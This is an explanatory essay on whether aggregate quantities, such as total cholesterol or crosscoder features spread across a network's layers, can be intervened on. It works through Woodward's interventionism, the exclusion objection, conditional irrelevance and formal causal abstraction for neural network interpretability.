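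BMI has both problems. Two people can reach a BMI of 25 by different routes, such as surgery and exercise, and Pearl can reasonably call the differences between the routes side effects. But they can also end up with different amounts of fat and muscle at the same BMI. Setting BMI to 25 leaves those amounts unspecified, even if the intervention has no side effects.

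## Can an aggregate be intervened on at all, on Woodward's account?

Pearl's $do$ operator describes a change to a model, but it doesn't specify which procedures in the world count as making that change. The philosopher James Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen* gives the best-known answer. It ties causation to intervention and lists the conditions a change must meet to count as an intervention. If you read the conditions strictly, no change to an aggregate meets them, so neither total cholesterol nor a feature spread over 18 layers could cause anything. Philosophers have mostly debated this when asking whether mental states cause behaviour, but much of the argument also applies to features.

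### Woodward's conditions

Suppose we want to know whether $X$ causes $Y$. Let $I$ stand for whatever the experimenter uses to change $X$. Woodward calls $I$ an intervention variable for $X$ with respect to $Y$ if it meets four conditions:

1. $I$ causes $X$.
2. $I$ acts as a switch. For some of its values, $X$ depends on $I$ alone, and the other causes of $X$ no longer influence it.
3. Every causal path from $I$ to $Y$ goes through $X$.
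4. $I$ is statistically independent of every cause of $Y$ that acts along a path avoiding $X$.

An intervention on $X$ occurs when $I$ takes a value that sets the value of $X$. In a given set of variables, $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$ if some possible intervention on $X$ would change $Y$, or its probability, while all the other variables in the set stay fixed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives examples of what goes wrong without the last two conditions. Low atmospheric pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings storms. An experimenter who sets the needle by hand to match the measured pressure violates condition 4, and the needle will still predict storms. Condition 3 fails when a doctor gives patients a useless drug and they recover faster because of a placebo effect. Philosophers call a change "fat-handed" if it reaches the effect by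 a route other than the target, as when a thick finger aimed at one key presses two.

The conditions are easy to meet at a single layer of a network. Let $X$ be the activation $h_9$ and let $I$ be the code that overwrites it. The code satisfies conditions 1 and 2 by replacing the old value, and condition 3 as long as it doesn't also edit layer 12. Condition 4 limits how the experimenter chooses the runs to edit. If they applied a "US states" edit only to prompts about California, the edited runs would mention states more often even if the edit did nothing.

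Adding a vector to $h_9$, by contrast, strictly speaking fails condition 2, because the result still depends on what the earlier layers computed. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reserve the term "hard intervention" for replacing a mechanism with a constant, and they call any operation on a causal model an "interventional". In their terms, adding a vector is an interventional on $h_9$ but not a hard intervention.

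Woodward's conditions use the word "causes", so they can't define causation for someone who doesn't already have the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this and argues that the account can be informative anyway. The circularity is only a minor problem in a network, since anyone can see from the code which activations feed into which.

### The exclusion objection

The argument against aggregates appears in Baumgartner's *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*. It originally concerned a decision that supervenes on a brain state, which means that the decision can't change unless the brain state changes too. The brain state causes an arm to move, and the question is whether the decision also causes the movement.

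The same argument applies to an aggregate $A$ with parts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and an outcome $Y$. Anything that changes $A$ must change at least one part, and the parts affect $Y$ directly, without going through $A$. So whatever changes $A$ also has a route to $Y$ that avoids $A$, which breaks condition 3, and it is correlated with causes of $Y$ on that route, which breaks condition 4. Every possible change to $A$ is therefore fat-handed, however careful the experimenter is. If causing $Y$ requires at least one possible intervention, $A$ does not cause $Y$.

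Leaving the parts off the list of variables doesn't help, because conditions 3 and 4 cover every cause of $Y$, listed or not. One could relax them to cover only listed variables, but Baumgartner shows that too many actions would then count as interventions. Suppose the experimenter who checks the pressure and then sets the barometer needle to match lists only their own action, the needle and the storm. The action doesn't cause the storm, and the pressure that links the two is missing from the list. The action would therefore count as an intervention on the needle, and we would conclude that the needle causes the storm.

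If the objection is sound, it also rules out features at a single layer as causes. The strength of such a feature is an aggregate too, since it is a weighted sum of the coordinates of $h_\ell$, and those coordinates affect the output directly. No feature could then cause anything a network does, which most people would take as a reason to look for a mistake in the argument.

### Woodward's reply

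In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, a 2011 preprint published in final form in 2015, Woodward claims that the argument is mistaken about what an experimenter must hold fixed. Experimenters hold other variables fixed to rule out rival explanations of a change in $Y$. Nobody would test the effect of total cholesterol by trying to change it while HDL and LDL stay the same.

Other philosophers have defended the same idea with an example from Stephen Yablo. A pigeon pecks at red things and nothing else, and someone shows it a scarlet card. You can't stop the card being red while keeping it scarlet, but this is no reason to deny that the pigeon pecks because the card is red. Similarly, a medical researcher testing a drug can't change its large-scale properties while its chemistry stays the same, but doesn't conclude that those properties are irrelevant to recovery.

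The reply relies on a principle about independent fixability. A set of variables has this property if you can set each variable to any of its values while setting the others to any of theirs. Suppose HDL and LDL have two possible values each, and their total has three. If the three variables were independently fixable, there would be 12 possible combinations, but there are only four. Woodward thinks it makes sense to demand independent fixability only of distinct variables, and a total isn't distinct from its parts.

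Baumgartner reconstructs the revised definition. Conditions 1 and 2 stay the same, and the other two gain an exemption:

- Every causal path from $I$ to $Y$ goes through $X$, or through a variable tied to $X$ by definition or supervenience.
- $I$ is independent of every cause of $Y$, apart from causes on those paths.

The definition of a direct cause changes to match, so the experimenter no longer has to hold fixed variables that are tied to $X$ or $Y$ in these ways. The ordinary controls still apply. The placebo effect still disqualifies the drug trial, for example, because a patient's expectations aren't part of what it is to have taken the drug. But an experimenter may now change an aggregate by changing its parts, so an edit to several layers can be an intervention on a multi-layer feature.

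### What the reply leaves open

Baumgartner replies that the revised definition decides a question that no experiment could decide. One hypothesis is that the decision and the brain state both cause the arm movement, and another is that only the brain state does, while the decision merely accompanies it. Their predictions differ only for an experiment that changes the decision while keeping the brain state fixed, which supervenience makes impossible. Yet the revised definition always favours the first hypothesis, because the decision counts as a cause if changing it goes along with a change in the movement.

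So the definition must rest on something other than evidence. It could be a substantive assumption that higher-level properties are never causally idle, which would need an argument. Or it could be a convention for drawing causal diagrams, in which case one could just as well adopt the convention of drawing as few arrows as possible. Woodward answers that the two diagrams represent the same causal structure, because they have the same implications for every manipulation anyone could perform. In *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) develop what they consider the strongest version of the exclusion argument about mental causes and propose a new way to escape it.

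But the rejoinder targets the view that mental properties have causal powers beyond those of the brain. Baumgartner accepts that a total is nothing over and above its parts, and that "total cholesterol causes heart disease" describes the same mechanism as a claim about HDL and LDL, in less detail. A feature's strength is also just arithmetic on activations. The rejoinder doesn't apply to features, because nobody needs to claim that a feature's strength has causal powers of its own.

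But Baumgartner also concludes that HDL and LDL can't confound a test of total cholesterol, which follows only if heart disease depends on nothing but their sum. In the example of the two shops, part of a total was a confounder.

Woodward's reply therefore shows that aggregates can be intervened on, but not that all interventions setting an aggregate to the same value have the same effect. Two drugs that bring total cholesterol to the same level, one through HDL and the other through LDL, both meet the revised conditions.

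The revised definition is also very permissive, since it requires only that *some* intervention change $Y$. For example, the sum of a person's LDL level and the number of socks they own counts as a cause of heart disease, because you can raise the sum by raising LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease. Similarly, any weighted sum of a network's activations would count as a cause of the output if it included one activation that affects the output.

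The exemption also permits edits that most researchers would want to exclude. A crosscoder feature supervenes on the full activation vectors at 18 layers. Suppose an experimenter sets a "US states" feature to 5 and, in the same edit, adds a large vector that makes the network write in French, chosen so that the encoder still outputs 5. The second change is fat-handed in the everyday sense, but the revised conditions permit it because it affects the output through the activations on which the feature supervenes. Narrowing the exemption to the components of the activations that the encoder reads would exclude the French vector, but it would not settle how to divide the change to the feature among the 18 layers.

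### Mutual manipulability

Philosophers of neuroscience have a parallel debate about which parts of a system belong to the mechanism for something the system does. In 2007, Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. Roughly, a part's activity belongs to the mechanism if an ideal intervention on the part would change what the whole does, and an ideal intervention on the whole would change what the part does. For example, damaging a rat's hippocampus impairs its navigation, and getting the rat to navigate makes cells in its hippocampus fire.

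"Ideal" refers to Woodward's conditions, so the exclusion objection applies to the second half of the test. You can only change how the rat navigates by changing something inside it. Putting it in a maze affects both its navigation and its hippocampus, and the effect on the hippocampus need not go through the navigation. Baumgartner and Casini have argued on these grounds that the experiments Craver's test calls for are impossible even in principle. They suggest instead that if nobody can find a way to change the navigation without also changing the hippocampus, the best explanation is that one partly constitutes the other.

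In the discussion below the blog post *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, its writer argues that the objection to Craver's test fails, and suggests refining the test to account for how a small-scale variable interacts with the others that make up the whole. Craver himself, however, stopped relying on interventions on the whole in later work with Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich. They hold that a part belongs to the mechanism if its activity lies causally between the mechanism's input and its output.

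Craver's original test would reveal almost nothing about which layers a crosscoder feature belongs to. Changing the activation at a layer changes the feature's strength whenever the encoder gives weight to that change, so this result only reflects the encoder's formula. In the other direction, setting the feature changes whichever layers the experimenter chose to edit. The later version of the test is more useful because it starts from the prompt. An experimenter can switch to a prompt that activates the feature and then find out which layers carry the difference through to the output.

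### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward also has a positive account of when an aggregate is a good variable to use in causal explanations. In 2008 he called the condition realisation independence, and he later developed it under the name conditional irrelevance. The parts of $A$ are conditionally irrelevant to $Y$ if $A$ makes a difference to $Y$ and, given the value of $A$, further differences in the parts make none. If $g(x)$ is the value that the parts $x$ give to the aggregate, the second requirement is

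$$g(x) = g(x') \;\Rightarrow\; P(Y \mid do(x)) = P(Y \mid do(x'))$$

The pigeon example meets this condition because, given that the card is red, whether it is scarlet or crimson makes no difference to the pecking.

One of Woodward's examples is closer to neural networks. Richard Andersen's laboratory recorded neurons in a region of the monkey brain involved in planning reaches, and used the combined signals to predict where a monkey intended to reach. Many different patterns of firing can correspond to the same intention. If they would all lead to the same reach, we can reasonably treat the intention as the cause and leave out the details of the firing pattern.

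The equation above is the condition for what Spirtes and Scheines call a determinate effect. They arrived at it by asking when an ambiguous instruction has a definite result, while Woodward arrived at it by asking when an explanation can leave out detail. Woodward also requires the aggregate to make a difference to the outcome. Without that requirement, every aggregate would pass the test whenever the outcome never changes.

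Conditional irrelevance excludes the bad cases that the revised definition allows. The sum of LDL and socks fails this condition because, at any given sum, the risk of heart disease depends on how much of the sum is LDL. The edit with the French vector shows that a feature's strength also fails if all edits are allowed, because two edits that set the feature to 5 can produce output in different languages.

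The condition can hold by degrees, although the equation is all or nothing. For an outcome measured on a scale, the largest disagreement between realisations of the value $a$ is

$$\delta(a) = \max_{g(x)=g(x')=a} \big|\, \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(x)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(x')] \,\big|$$

Whether the choice of realisation matters depends on how large $\delta(a)$ is compared with the change in $Y$ when $a$ itself changes. Suppose that raising a feature from 2 to 5 increases the probability of the next token "Texas" by about 0.4. If different ways of setting the feature to 5 give probabilities within 0.02 of each other, we can ignore the choice of realisation for most purposes. If they differ by 0.5, which is more than the change from raising the feature, we learn very little from "the effect of setting the feature to 5".

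The size of $\delta(a)$ also depends on which realisations we include. An edit sets 18,000 numbers but has to satisfy only one equation, so someone who looks hard enough will nearly always find a strange one with an unusual effect. Conditional irrelevance is a realistic goal only for a restricted family of edits, such as multiples of the feature's decoder vectors or activations that the network produces on ordinary text. Huang's advice to state which changes are permitted therefore applies to features too.

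### Judging an intervention by its result

Restricting the family of edits lets the experimenter cheat, perhaps without noticing. When an edit has an unexpected effect, the experimenter can always decide that it wasn't a proper way to set the feature. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, prove that this reasoning can make a causal model impossible to refute.

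They begin with a dialogue. Omar has two jointly normal variables, $A$ and $B$, with means of 0, variances of 1 and 2 respectively, and a covariance of 1. A model in which $A$ causes $B$ fits these data as well as one in which $B$ causes $A$. Sofia is sure that $A$ causes $B$, so she predicts that if Omar sets $B$ to 5, $A$ will keep its usual distribution. Omar does something that makes $B$ equal 5, but $A$ is now always 1. Sofia tells him that he must have intervened on $A$ as well. He tries something else, and this time $B$ is 5 and $A$ has its usual distribution. Sofia says that she was right.

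Sofia accepted an action as "setting $B$ to 5" only after it produced the result she predicted, so her objection to the first attempt is weaker than it sounds. A rival who believes that $B$ causes $A$ could do the same. On the rival's model, setting $B$ to 5 gives $A$ a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5, and the rival could dismiss any other result as a botched intervention.

Jørgensen and colleagues separate actions, which people perform in the world, from interventions, which are operations on a model. An interpretation is a rule for deciding which actions count as which interventions. Under Sofia's rule, taken from the textbook definition, an action counts as an intervention on certain variables if it changes their mechanisms as intended, leaves every other mechanism alone and adds no new dependencies. But an action meets these requirements exactly when it produces the distribution that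 the model predicts for the intervention. So under this rule, no experiment can contradict a model that fits the ordinary data.

The obvious response is to find a better rule. The paper lists four properties that one would want it to have:

- **D1.** If an action produces exactly the distribution that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- **D2.** An action doesn't count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
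- **D3.** Whether an action counts as a given intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- **D4.** An action that creates dependencies the causal graph doesn't allow isn't an intervention at all.

Each of these seems harmless, but together they lead back to Sofia's rule for any action that changes the data at all. Suppose an action counts as intervention $d$. By D4, its result is compatible with the graph, so the model contains some intervention $b$, perhaps a complicated one that changes every mechanism, whose predicted result matches what happened. If we add $b$ to the list of interventions under consideration, the action still counts as $d$, by D3, and now also counts as $b$, by D1. By D2, $d$ and $b$ must have the same predicted result. So the model's prediction for $d$ is correct for any action that counts as $d$.

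### Rules that allow a model to fail

To escape the circle, one has to give up at least one of the four properties. One option is to drop D1 and recognise only "perfect" interventions, which make a variable independent of its usual causes. The experimenter can then no longer explain away a surprising result as a subtle change to some other mechanism. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with total cholesterol, but the arithmetic works for any aggregate of this form. Let $A = x_1 + x_2$, where the parts are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

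$$Y = 2x_1 - x_2 + \text{noise}$$

In the ordinary data, $Y$ rises by an average of 0.5 for each unit of $A$. An action that raises the mean of $x_1$ by 1 also raises the mean of $A$ by 1. A model in which $A$ causes $Y$ with that slope therefore predicts that $Y$ will rise by 0.5, but it actually rises by 2. The experimenter can discover this error without knowing that $A$ has parts.

Under Sofia's rule, the same model is not refuted. The action changed the relation between $A$ and $Y$, so it counts as tampering with $Y$ too. A shift in the means of the parts counts as a clean intervention on $A$ only if it raises both parts equally, and such shifts give exactly the predicted 0.5.

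Another option is to drop D2, so that an action counts as an intervention on $B$ if it sets $B$ as intended, whatever else it does. Omar's first attempt would then count as setting $B$ to 5, and it would refute Sofia's model. But it would do so even if $A$ really does cause $B$, because a correct model also fails when an action changes several variables at once. For the aggregate above, this rule rejects both causal directions. The model in which $Y$ causes $A$ predicts that $A$ rises by a sixth of a unit for each unit of $Y$, but raising $x_1$ by half a unit increases $Y$ by 1 and $A$ by 0.5.

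But aggregation can help under this rule. Suppose $Y = x_1 + x_2 + \text{noise}$ and the available actions set $x_1$, $x_2$ or both. A model that includes the two parts separately fails, because setting both also counts as setting only $x_1$. A model with just $A = x_1 + x_2$ and $Y$ passes every test, since each action is now a change to one variable. The parts have equal effects, so they are conditionally irrelevant to $Y$ given $A$, and how someone changes the total makes no difference to $Y$.

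A third rule accepts only the simplest action that sets the variable as intended. For example, suppose there are six positions in a row, with a reward of +1 at odd positions and −1 at even ones. Someone who picks positions at random gets +1 two thirds of the time on the left (positions 1 to 3) and one third of the time on the right. A model in which going left causes a two-thirds chance of +1 is right if the simplest way to go left is to choose among the three left positions at random. If the simplest way is to walk the shortest distance, which in this example means going to position 2, the reward is always −1 and the model is wrong. An experimenter who always makes the shortest edit that gives a feature the required strength follows a rule of this kind, but which edit is shortest depends on how the experimenter weighs a change at one layer against a change at another.

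Jørgensen and colleagues think that most sciences can rely on unstated agreements about what counts as a proper experiment, but they doubt that such agreements exist for language models. For example, a developer might try to make a model more honest by training it on human feedback or to follow written principles. Researchers have no shared intuition about whether these are the same intervention on honesty. Feature editing can run into a similar problem if a researcher tries an edit at every layer and assumes the feature is "really" at the layer where the edit has the largest effect.

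The paper notes that individual activations in a neural network are an exception to its argument, because an experimenter can tell that an edit changed $h_9$ without inferring it from the output. For a feature, the experimenter still needs a rule that links each of its values to particular edits, and must choose that rule before seeing the edits' effects.

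## What does causal abstraction require of such an intervention?

In the theory of causal abstraction, the rule that links a feature's values to edits of the network's activations is part of the claim being tested. The theory compares a detailed causal model of a system with a simple one and tests whether matching interventions have matching effects. For a language model, the detailed model contains every activation, while the simple one might contain just a "US states" feature and the next token.

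### Two maps and a condition

We call the detailed model $L$, for low-level, and the simple one $H$, for high-level. A map $\tau$ translates states by taking the values of all the variables in $L$ and returning values for the variables in $H$. In the cholesterol example, $\tau$ adds HDL and LDL to get total cholesterol and leaves heart disease unchanged. For a crosscoder feature, $\tau$ applies the encoder to the activations to get the feature's strength. Another map, $\omega$, translates interventions, for example from "set HDL to High and LDL to Low" to "set total cholesterol to Medium".

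The theory's central requirement is that

$$\tau\big(\text{Run}(L_i)\big) = \text{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ on an agreed list. Here $L_i$ is the detailed model under intervention $i$, and "Run" gives the state that a model ends up in. On the left, someone intervenes on the detailed model and then translates the result. On the right, they translate the intervention and then work out the result in the simple model. Both routes must lead to the same state, which mathematicians express by saying that intervening and translating commute.

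This implicitly rules out harmful ambiguity. If two different edits both translate to "set the feature to 5", the right-hand side is the same for both, so the left-hand side must be too. All the listed ways of setting the feature to 5 must therefore have the same effect on everything that $H$ includes.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues introduced the requirement in a probabilistic form in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). The two routes must lead to the same probability distribution, and if they do, $H$ is an exact transformation of $L$. They prove, for example, that averaging many causes gives an exact transformation if each cause has the same total effect on the outcomes. This is the earlier condition that effects be proportional to weights, with all the weights equal.

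They also place two requirements on $\omega$. Every intervention in $H$ must have at least one counterpart in $L$, so that the simple model describes only actions that someone could perform. $\omega$ must also preserve the way interventions build on each other. In their example of a room with two light bulbs, you can remove one bulb and then the other without undoing the first removal, and the translated interventions must combine in the same way. Edits to crosscoder features can fail this second requirement, because setting a second feature changes the same activation vectors again, which may shift the value the encoder computes for the first.

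Whether a simpler model works depends on which interventions are agreed on. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes an election with 99 voters in three groups, where a campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. The simpler model keeps the groups' vote totals and the winner. It works well as long as running advertisements is the only permitted intervention. But if someone can also make voter 3 vote yes, it isn't clear how to represent that in a model that contains only totals. In a network, changing a prompt is like running an advertisement, and overwriting an activation is like changing a single vote.

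### Stricter definitions

Beckers and Halpern argue that exact transformations are too easy to obtain. In their most extreme example, two unrelated models are exact transformations of each other because the only allowed intervention is to do nothing and a single background condition has probability 1.

Their first remedy, a uniform transformation, requires a match for every probability distribution over background conditions. In a network, the background conditions are the prompts. Two edits could produce the same spread of next tokens over 1,000 prompts but different tokens on individual prompts. An exact transformation allows this if $H$ doesn't record the prompt, but a uniform transformation doesn't, because the match must also hold when all the probability is on one prompt. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) answers the same objection by imposing the consistency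 requirement independently of probabilities.

But a uniform transformation still lets the modeller choose $\omega$ freely, and Beckers and Halpern show that this is too permissive. In one of their models $X_1$ causes $X_2$, and in another the two are unrelated. If the modeller pairs "set $X_1$ to 1" in the first model with "set both to 1" in the second, each model counts as a uniform transformation of the other. They therefore derive $\omega$ from $\tau$. They apply $\tau$ to every low-level state compatible with an intervention. If the resulting set is exactly the set of states compatible with some high-level intervention, $\omega$ maps the low-level intervention to that high-level one. Otherwise the low-level intervention has no translation.

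For example, setting HDL to High and LDL to Low fixes total cholesterol at Medium and leaves only heart disease undetermined, so it translates to "set total cholesterol to Medium". Setting only HDL to High has no translation, because the total could still be Medium or High, and no intervention on the total matches that.

The same rule has an odd consequence for a crosscoder feature when someone fixes only the activation vector at layer 9. The definition lets the other 17 vectors take any values, so the encoder could still output any strength. The edit is therefore compatible with every state of $H$, so it translates to "do nothing". In practice the edit may well change the feature's strength, and then the two routes disagree. Beckers and Halpern meet the same problem with an object's mass when the high-level variables are its kinetic and potential energy. They solve it by excluding interventions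 that fix only the mass from the allowed interventions.

With $\omega$ derived in this way, $H$ is a $\tau$-abstraction of $L$ if the two routes agree under every background condition and every state of $H$ has a counterpart in $L$. The second requirement stops $H$ from being more detailed than $L$.

A strong abstraction must also allow every possible intervention on $H$. Beckers and Halpern give an example that fails this requirement. In a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, the high-level variables are the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. Because the two halves share a quarter of the grid, no intervention on pixels sets one count and leaves the other free, though you can set both at once. This resembles the failure of independent fixability in Woodward's discussion of totals and parts. Two crosscoder features have a similar problem if their encoders take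 the same activations as input, since fixing those activations fixes both features.

Constructive abstraction, the strictest version, divides the low-level variables into groups that don't overlap, gives each high-level variable one group, and ignores any variables left over. The value of each high-level variable depends only on its own group. Beckers and Halpern expect this version to be the most useful in practice, and interpretability researchers have mostly built on it.

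### The cholesterol cases

Total cholesterol fails the test when HDL and LDL have opposite effects on heart disease. Both ways of producing Medium cholesterol translate to "set the total to Medium", but they lead to different risks. The simple model makes the same prediction for both, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

If we shorten the list to just the intervention through LDL, the simple model can pass. As with shop B, though, it then needs a hidden common cause to explain why setting the total gives different results from observing it.

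When HDL and LDL have the same effect, the simple model is an exact transformation. The body and the definition of total cholesterol stay the same if we add Disease 1 to the model, but the test fails again because the risk of that disease depends on which kind of cholesterol is High.

Even in the successful case, only the probabilities match. A $\tau$-abstraction requires each person to have the same outcome under both interventions. Under each intervention, 30% of people could get heart disease, but they could be different people. The table of risks can't show whether this happens, and neither could a trial, since we can't observe the same person's outcome under both interventions. With a network, one can run the same prompt under both edits and compare the results.

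### From circuits to networks

Geiger and colleagues, who adapted the theory to neural networks, give an example small enough to check by hand in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The network receives four inputs, grouped into two pairs, and has to decide whether both pairs stand in the same relation, meaning that both match or neither does. The proposed high-level model has a variable $B_1$ for whether the first pair matches, a variable $B_2$ for whether the second pair matches, and an output that is true when $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree.

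Two units in the network's first hidden layer deal with the first pair:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

The units $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0 if the inputs match, and exactly one is positive if the inputs differ. So $B_1$ corresponds to the group $\{h_1, h_2\}$, and it is "true" when the two units are equal.

Researchers test the proposal with interchange interventions, which set a variable to the value it would have had on another input. On the base input (1, 1, 0, 0), both pairs match, so the answer is yes. On the source input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first pair doesn't match, and the two units have the values 1 and 0. Copying those values into the run on the base input should make $B_1$ false and leave $B_2$ true, so the high-level model predicts that the answer changes to no. The network's answer does change. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share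 of such swaps on which the network and the high-level model agree.

One advantage of interchange interventions is that they only use values that the network itself produces. Geiger and colleagues allow for this by letting the map from a group to its high-level variable be partial, which means that some combinations of values have no high-level meaning. For example, no input sets both $h_1$ and $h_2$ to 5, because the two units can't both be positive. A map that covered every combination would classify (5, 5) as a match because the units are equal. But the next layer uses only their sum, so (5, 5) has the same effect on it as (10, 0), which should count as a mismatch. A partial map can leave (5, 5) out.

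In trained networks, high-level variables rarely correspond to separate groups of neurons. When Geiger's group trained a network on a version of this task, they found no such groups, but they did find a match after rotating the space of activations in a hidden layer. Distributed interchange interventions build on this by converting the activations to new coordinates, swapping some of those coordinates between runs, and converting back. The change of coordinates must be reversible so that it loses no information. How flexible it may be is a separate problem, because a sufficiently flexible map can make almost any algorithm fit.

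A crosscoder doesn't provide a reversible change of coordinates, because it typically reconstructs activations with some error and may have more features than there are activations. One could use the encoder directions of a few features as coordinates and add other coordinates to complete the set. But then the choice of those other coordinates determines what stays fixed when someone changes a feature, just as changing $C$ while holding $D$ fixed meant something different from moving one particle.

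### One variable, several layers

The definition of constructive abstraction allows a group to span several layers. Suppose a "US states" variable is assigned one coordinate of the activations at each of layers 6, 9 and 12, and its strength is the sum of these three coordinates.

A hard intervention on this variable has to set all three coordinates. It replaces the mechanisms of the coordinates at layers 9 and 12 with constants, so they no longer depend on layer 6. Steering at layer 6 alone doesn't qualify, even if the later layers change so that the sum reaches the intended value. Causal abstraction therefore specifies which variables the experimenter must set, but not which values to give them, since (5, 0, 0), (0, 0, 5) and (2, 2, 1) all add up to 5.

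If the network only ever produces gradual patterns such as (2, 2, 1), the modeller can use a partial map, which gives the other two settings no high-level meaning. There are then fewer ways to set the feature to 5, so the requirement that they all have the same effect is easier to meet. But the simple model makes no prediction about the excluded settings, so an experiment with one of them can't count for or against it. The researcher has to add this restriction, because a crosscoder's encoder returns a number for any combination of activations.

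Interchange interventions are a natural way to set the strength of a feature that spans three layers. The experimenter finds a prompt on which the feature has strength 5 and copies all three coordinates from that run, which determines how the feature is divided among the layers. The division might be different on another prompt with strength 5, but commutation requires that copying from either prompt give the same result. One can therefore test a feature by collecting many prompts on which it has the same strength, copying from each in turn into the same base run, and checking that the results match.

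*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) allows variables to be grouped only if no causal path leaves a group and later returns to it. Features that span several layers can violate this condition. Suppose one feature includes coordinates at layers 6 and 12, and another includes a coordinate at layer 9. Layer 6 can influence layer 9, which can influence layer 12, so each feature can be a cause of the other. This will be common when features extend over most of a model's layers.

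In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues allow such cycles and note that abstraction often creates them even when the original model has none. Their definitions still apply, but a model with cycles may have several solutions or none. The high-level model's prediction may therefore be unclear when two features influence each other.

### Stating how the value comes about

If different ways of setting a feature have different effects, and the modeller doesn't want to exclude any of them, exact abstraction fails. The modeller can then specify how likely each one is. Take a feature whose strength is the sum of its contributions at an earlier and a later layer, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2. Ignore any influence of the earlier layer on the later one, and suppose that the feature raises the network's score for the token "Texas" by

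$$3x_{\text{early}} + x_{\text{late}}$$

There are three ways to set the strength to 2. The last column gives made-up figures for how often each occurs when the strength is 2 on ordinary text.

| Early layer | Late layer | Increase in score | Share on ordinary text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 30% |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 60% |

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) measures how far the two routes diverge in the worst case. In this example, a simple model that predicts an increase of 4 is off by at most 2, and no other single prediction has a smaller maximum error.

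However, the worst case may be one that nobody cares about. Beckers and colleagues point out that when we set a room to 70°F, we don't consider heating one corner to an extreme temperature and freezing the rest so that the average comes out right. They therefore introduce an intervention distribution, which states how likely each low-level intervention is, given the high-level one. The error then becomes an average over that distribution. With the shares in the table, predicting an increase of 4 gives an average error of 1.4, and predicting the mean increase, 3, gives 1.2. Predicting 2, the lowest of the three possible results, gives the smallest average error, 1.0. This ranking depends on measuring error by the absolute difference, and they leave the choice of measure to the modeller.

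*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) uses a similar distribution, called an intervention kernel. For each value of a high-level variable, the kernel gives a probability distribution over settings of the low-level variables, so it maps in the opposite direction from $\omega$. With $\omega$, the simple model must be right about every listed intervention that translates to "set the strength to 2", whereas with a kernel it only has to predict the distribution of results when one of them is chosen at random. In the example, a model that predicts increases of 6, 4 and 2 with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 has no error.

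Rischel and Weichwald object to choosing a measure of distance between outcomes, because it requires the modeller to decide how much the newly invented high-level variables matter. They use the Jensen-Shannon distance instead, which reflects how easily one could tell which of two probability distributions a result came from. But if the true increase is always 4, this distance treats a firm prediction of 4.1 as being as bad as a firm prediction of 40, since both are easy to tell from 4.

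The advantage of the Jensen-Shannon distance is that when someone simplifies a model in several steps, the combined error is at most the sum of the errors from each step. In one example, two air conditioners affect a room's temperature, and a modeller removes first one influence and then the other. The two steps have Jensen-Shannon errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the combined error is 0.37. Under the more common Kullback-Leibler divergence, the steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39, but the combined error is 1.52, which is above their sum. This matters for interpretability because researchers often simplify in stages, for example by first describing a network with dictionary features and then grouping the features.

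### Where the distribution comes from

None of this settles which distribution to use. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, work with abstractions learned from data, such as a summary of several gene mutations that retains their influence on a mouse's body mass. They describe an "intervention decoder" that uses Bayes' rule to turn a value $t$ of the summary back into probabilities for the detailed settings $x$:

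$$p^\star(x \mid t) = \frac{q(t \mid x)\,p^\star(x)}{\sum_{x'} q(t \mid x')\,p^\star(x')}$$

Here $q(t \mid x)$ is the probability that the setting $x$ receives the summary value $t$, and $p^\star(x)$ is a prior over settings that the modeller chooses. Simoes and colleagues use a uniform prior in practice. In the example above, each of the three settings then has a probability of one third, and the mean increase is 4. Real activations have no such easy default, because the activations that give a crosscoder feature a strength of 5 form an infinitely large set, and no probability distribution is uniform over all of it.

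Economists face the same choice, often without noticing, when they study treatments such as years of education, which combine many kinds of schooling with different effects on wages. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026) argue that "any causal claim about any aggregate treatment presupposes" an explicit distribution over the components. This distribution must meet three conditions for the usual interpretation of a linear effect to hold: the intervention must cut the components off from their usual causes, the components must add up to the stated total, and a one-unit increase must have the same effect from any starting point.

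If the effects are linear and the distribution meets these conditions, the mean effect of changing the total is the same as if every change followed one fixed direction, given by the average division among the components. In the feature example, an equal average division between the layers gives an effect of $3(0.5) + 1(0.5) = 2$ per unit. An average of one quarter in the early layer and three quarters in the late one gives $3(0.25) + 1(0.75) = 1.5$. The mean effect doesn't depend on how much individual interventions vary around the average division.

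Tsao and colleagues add that observing cases where the total happens to have the desired value isn't enough, since the components and the outcome may share a cause. Someone who looks only at prompts on which a feature is naturally strong makes this mistake.

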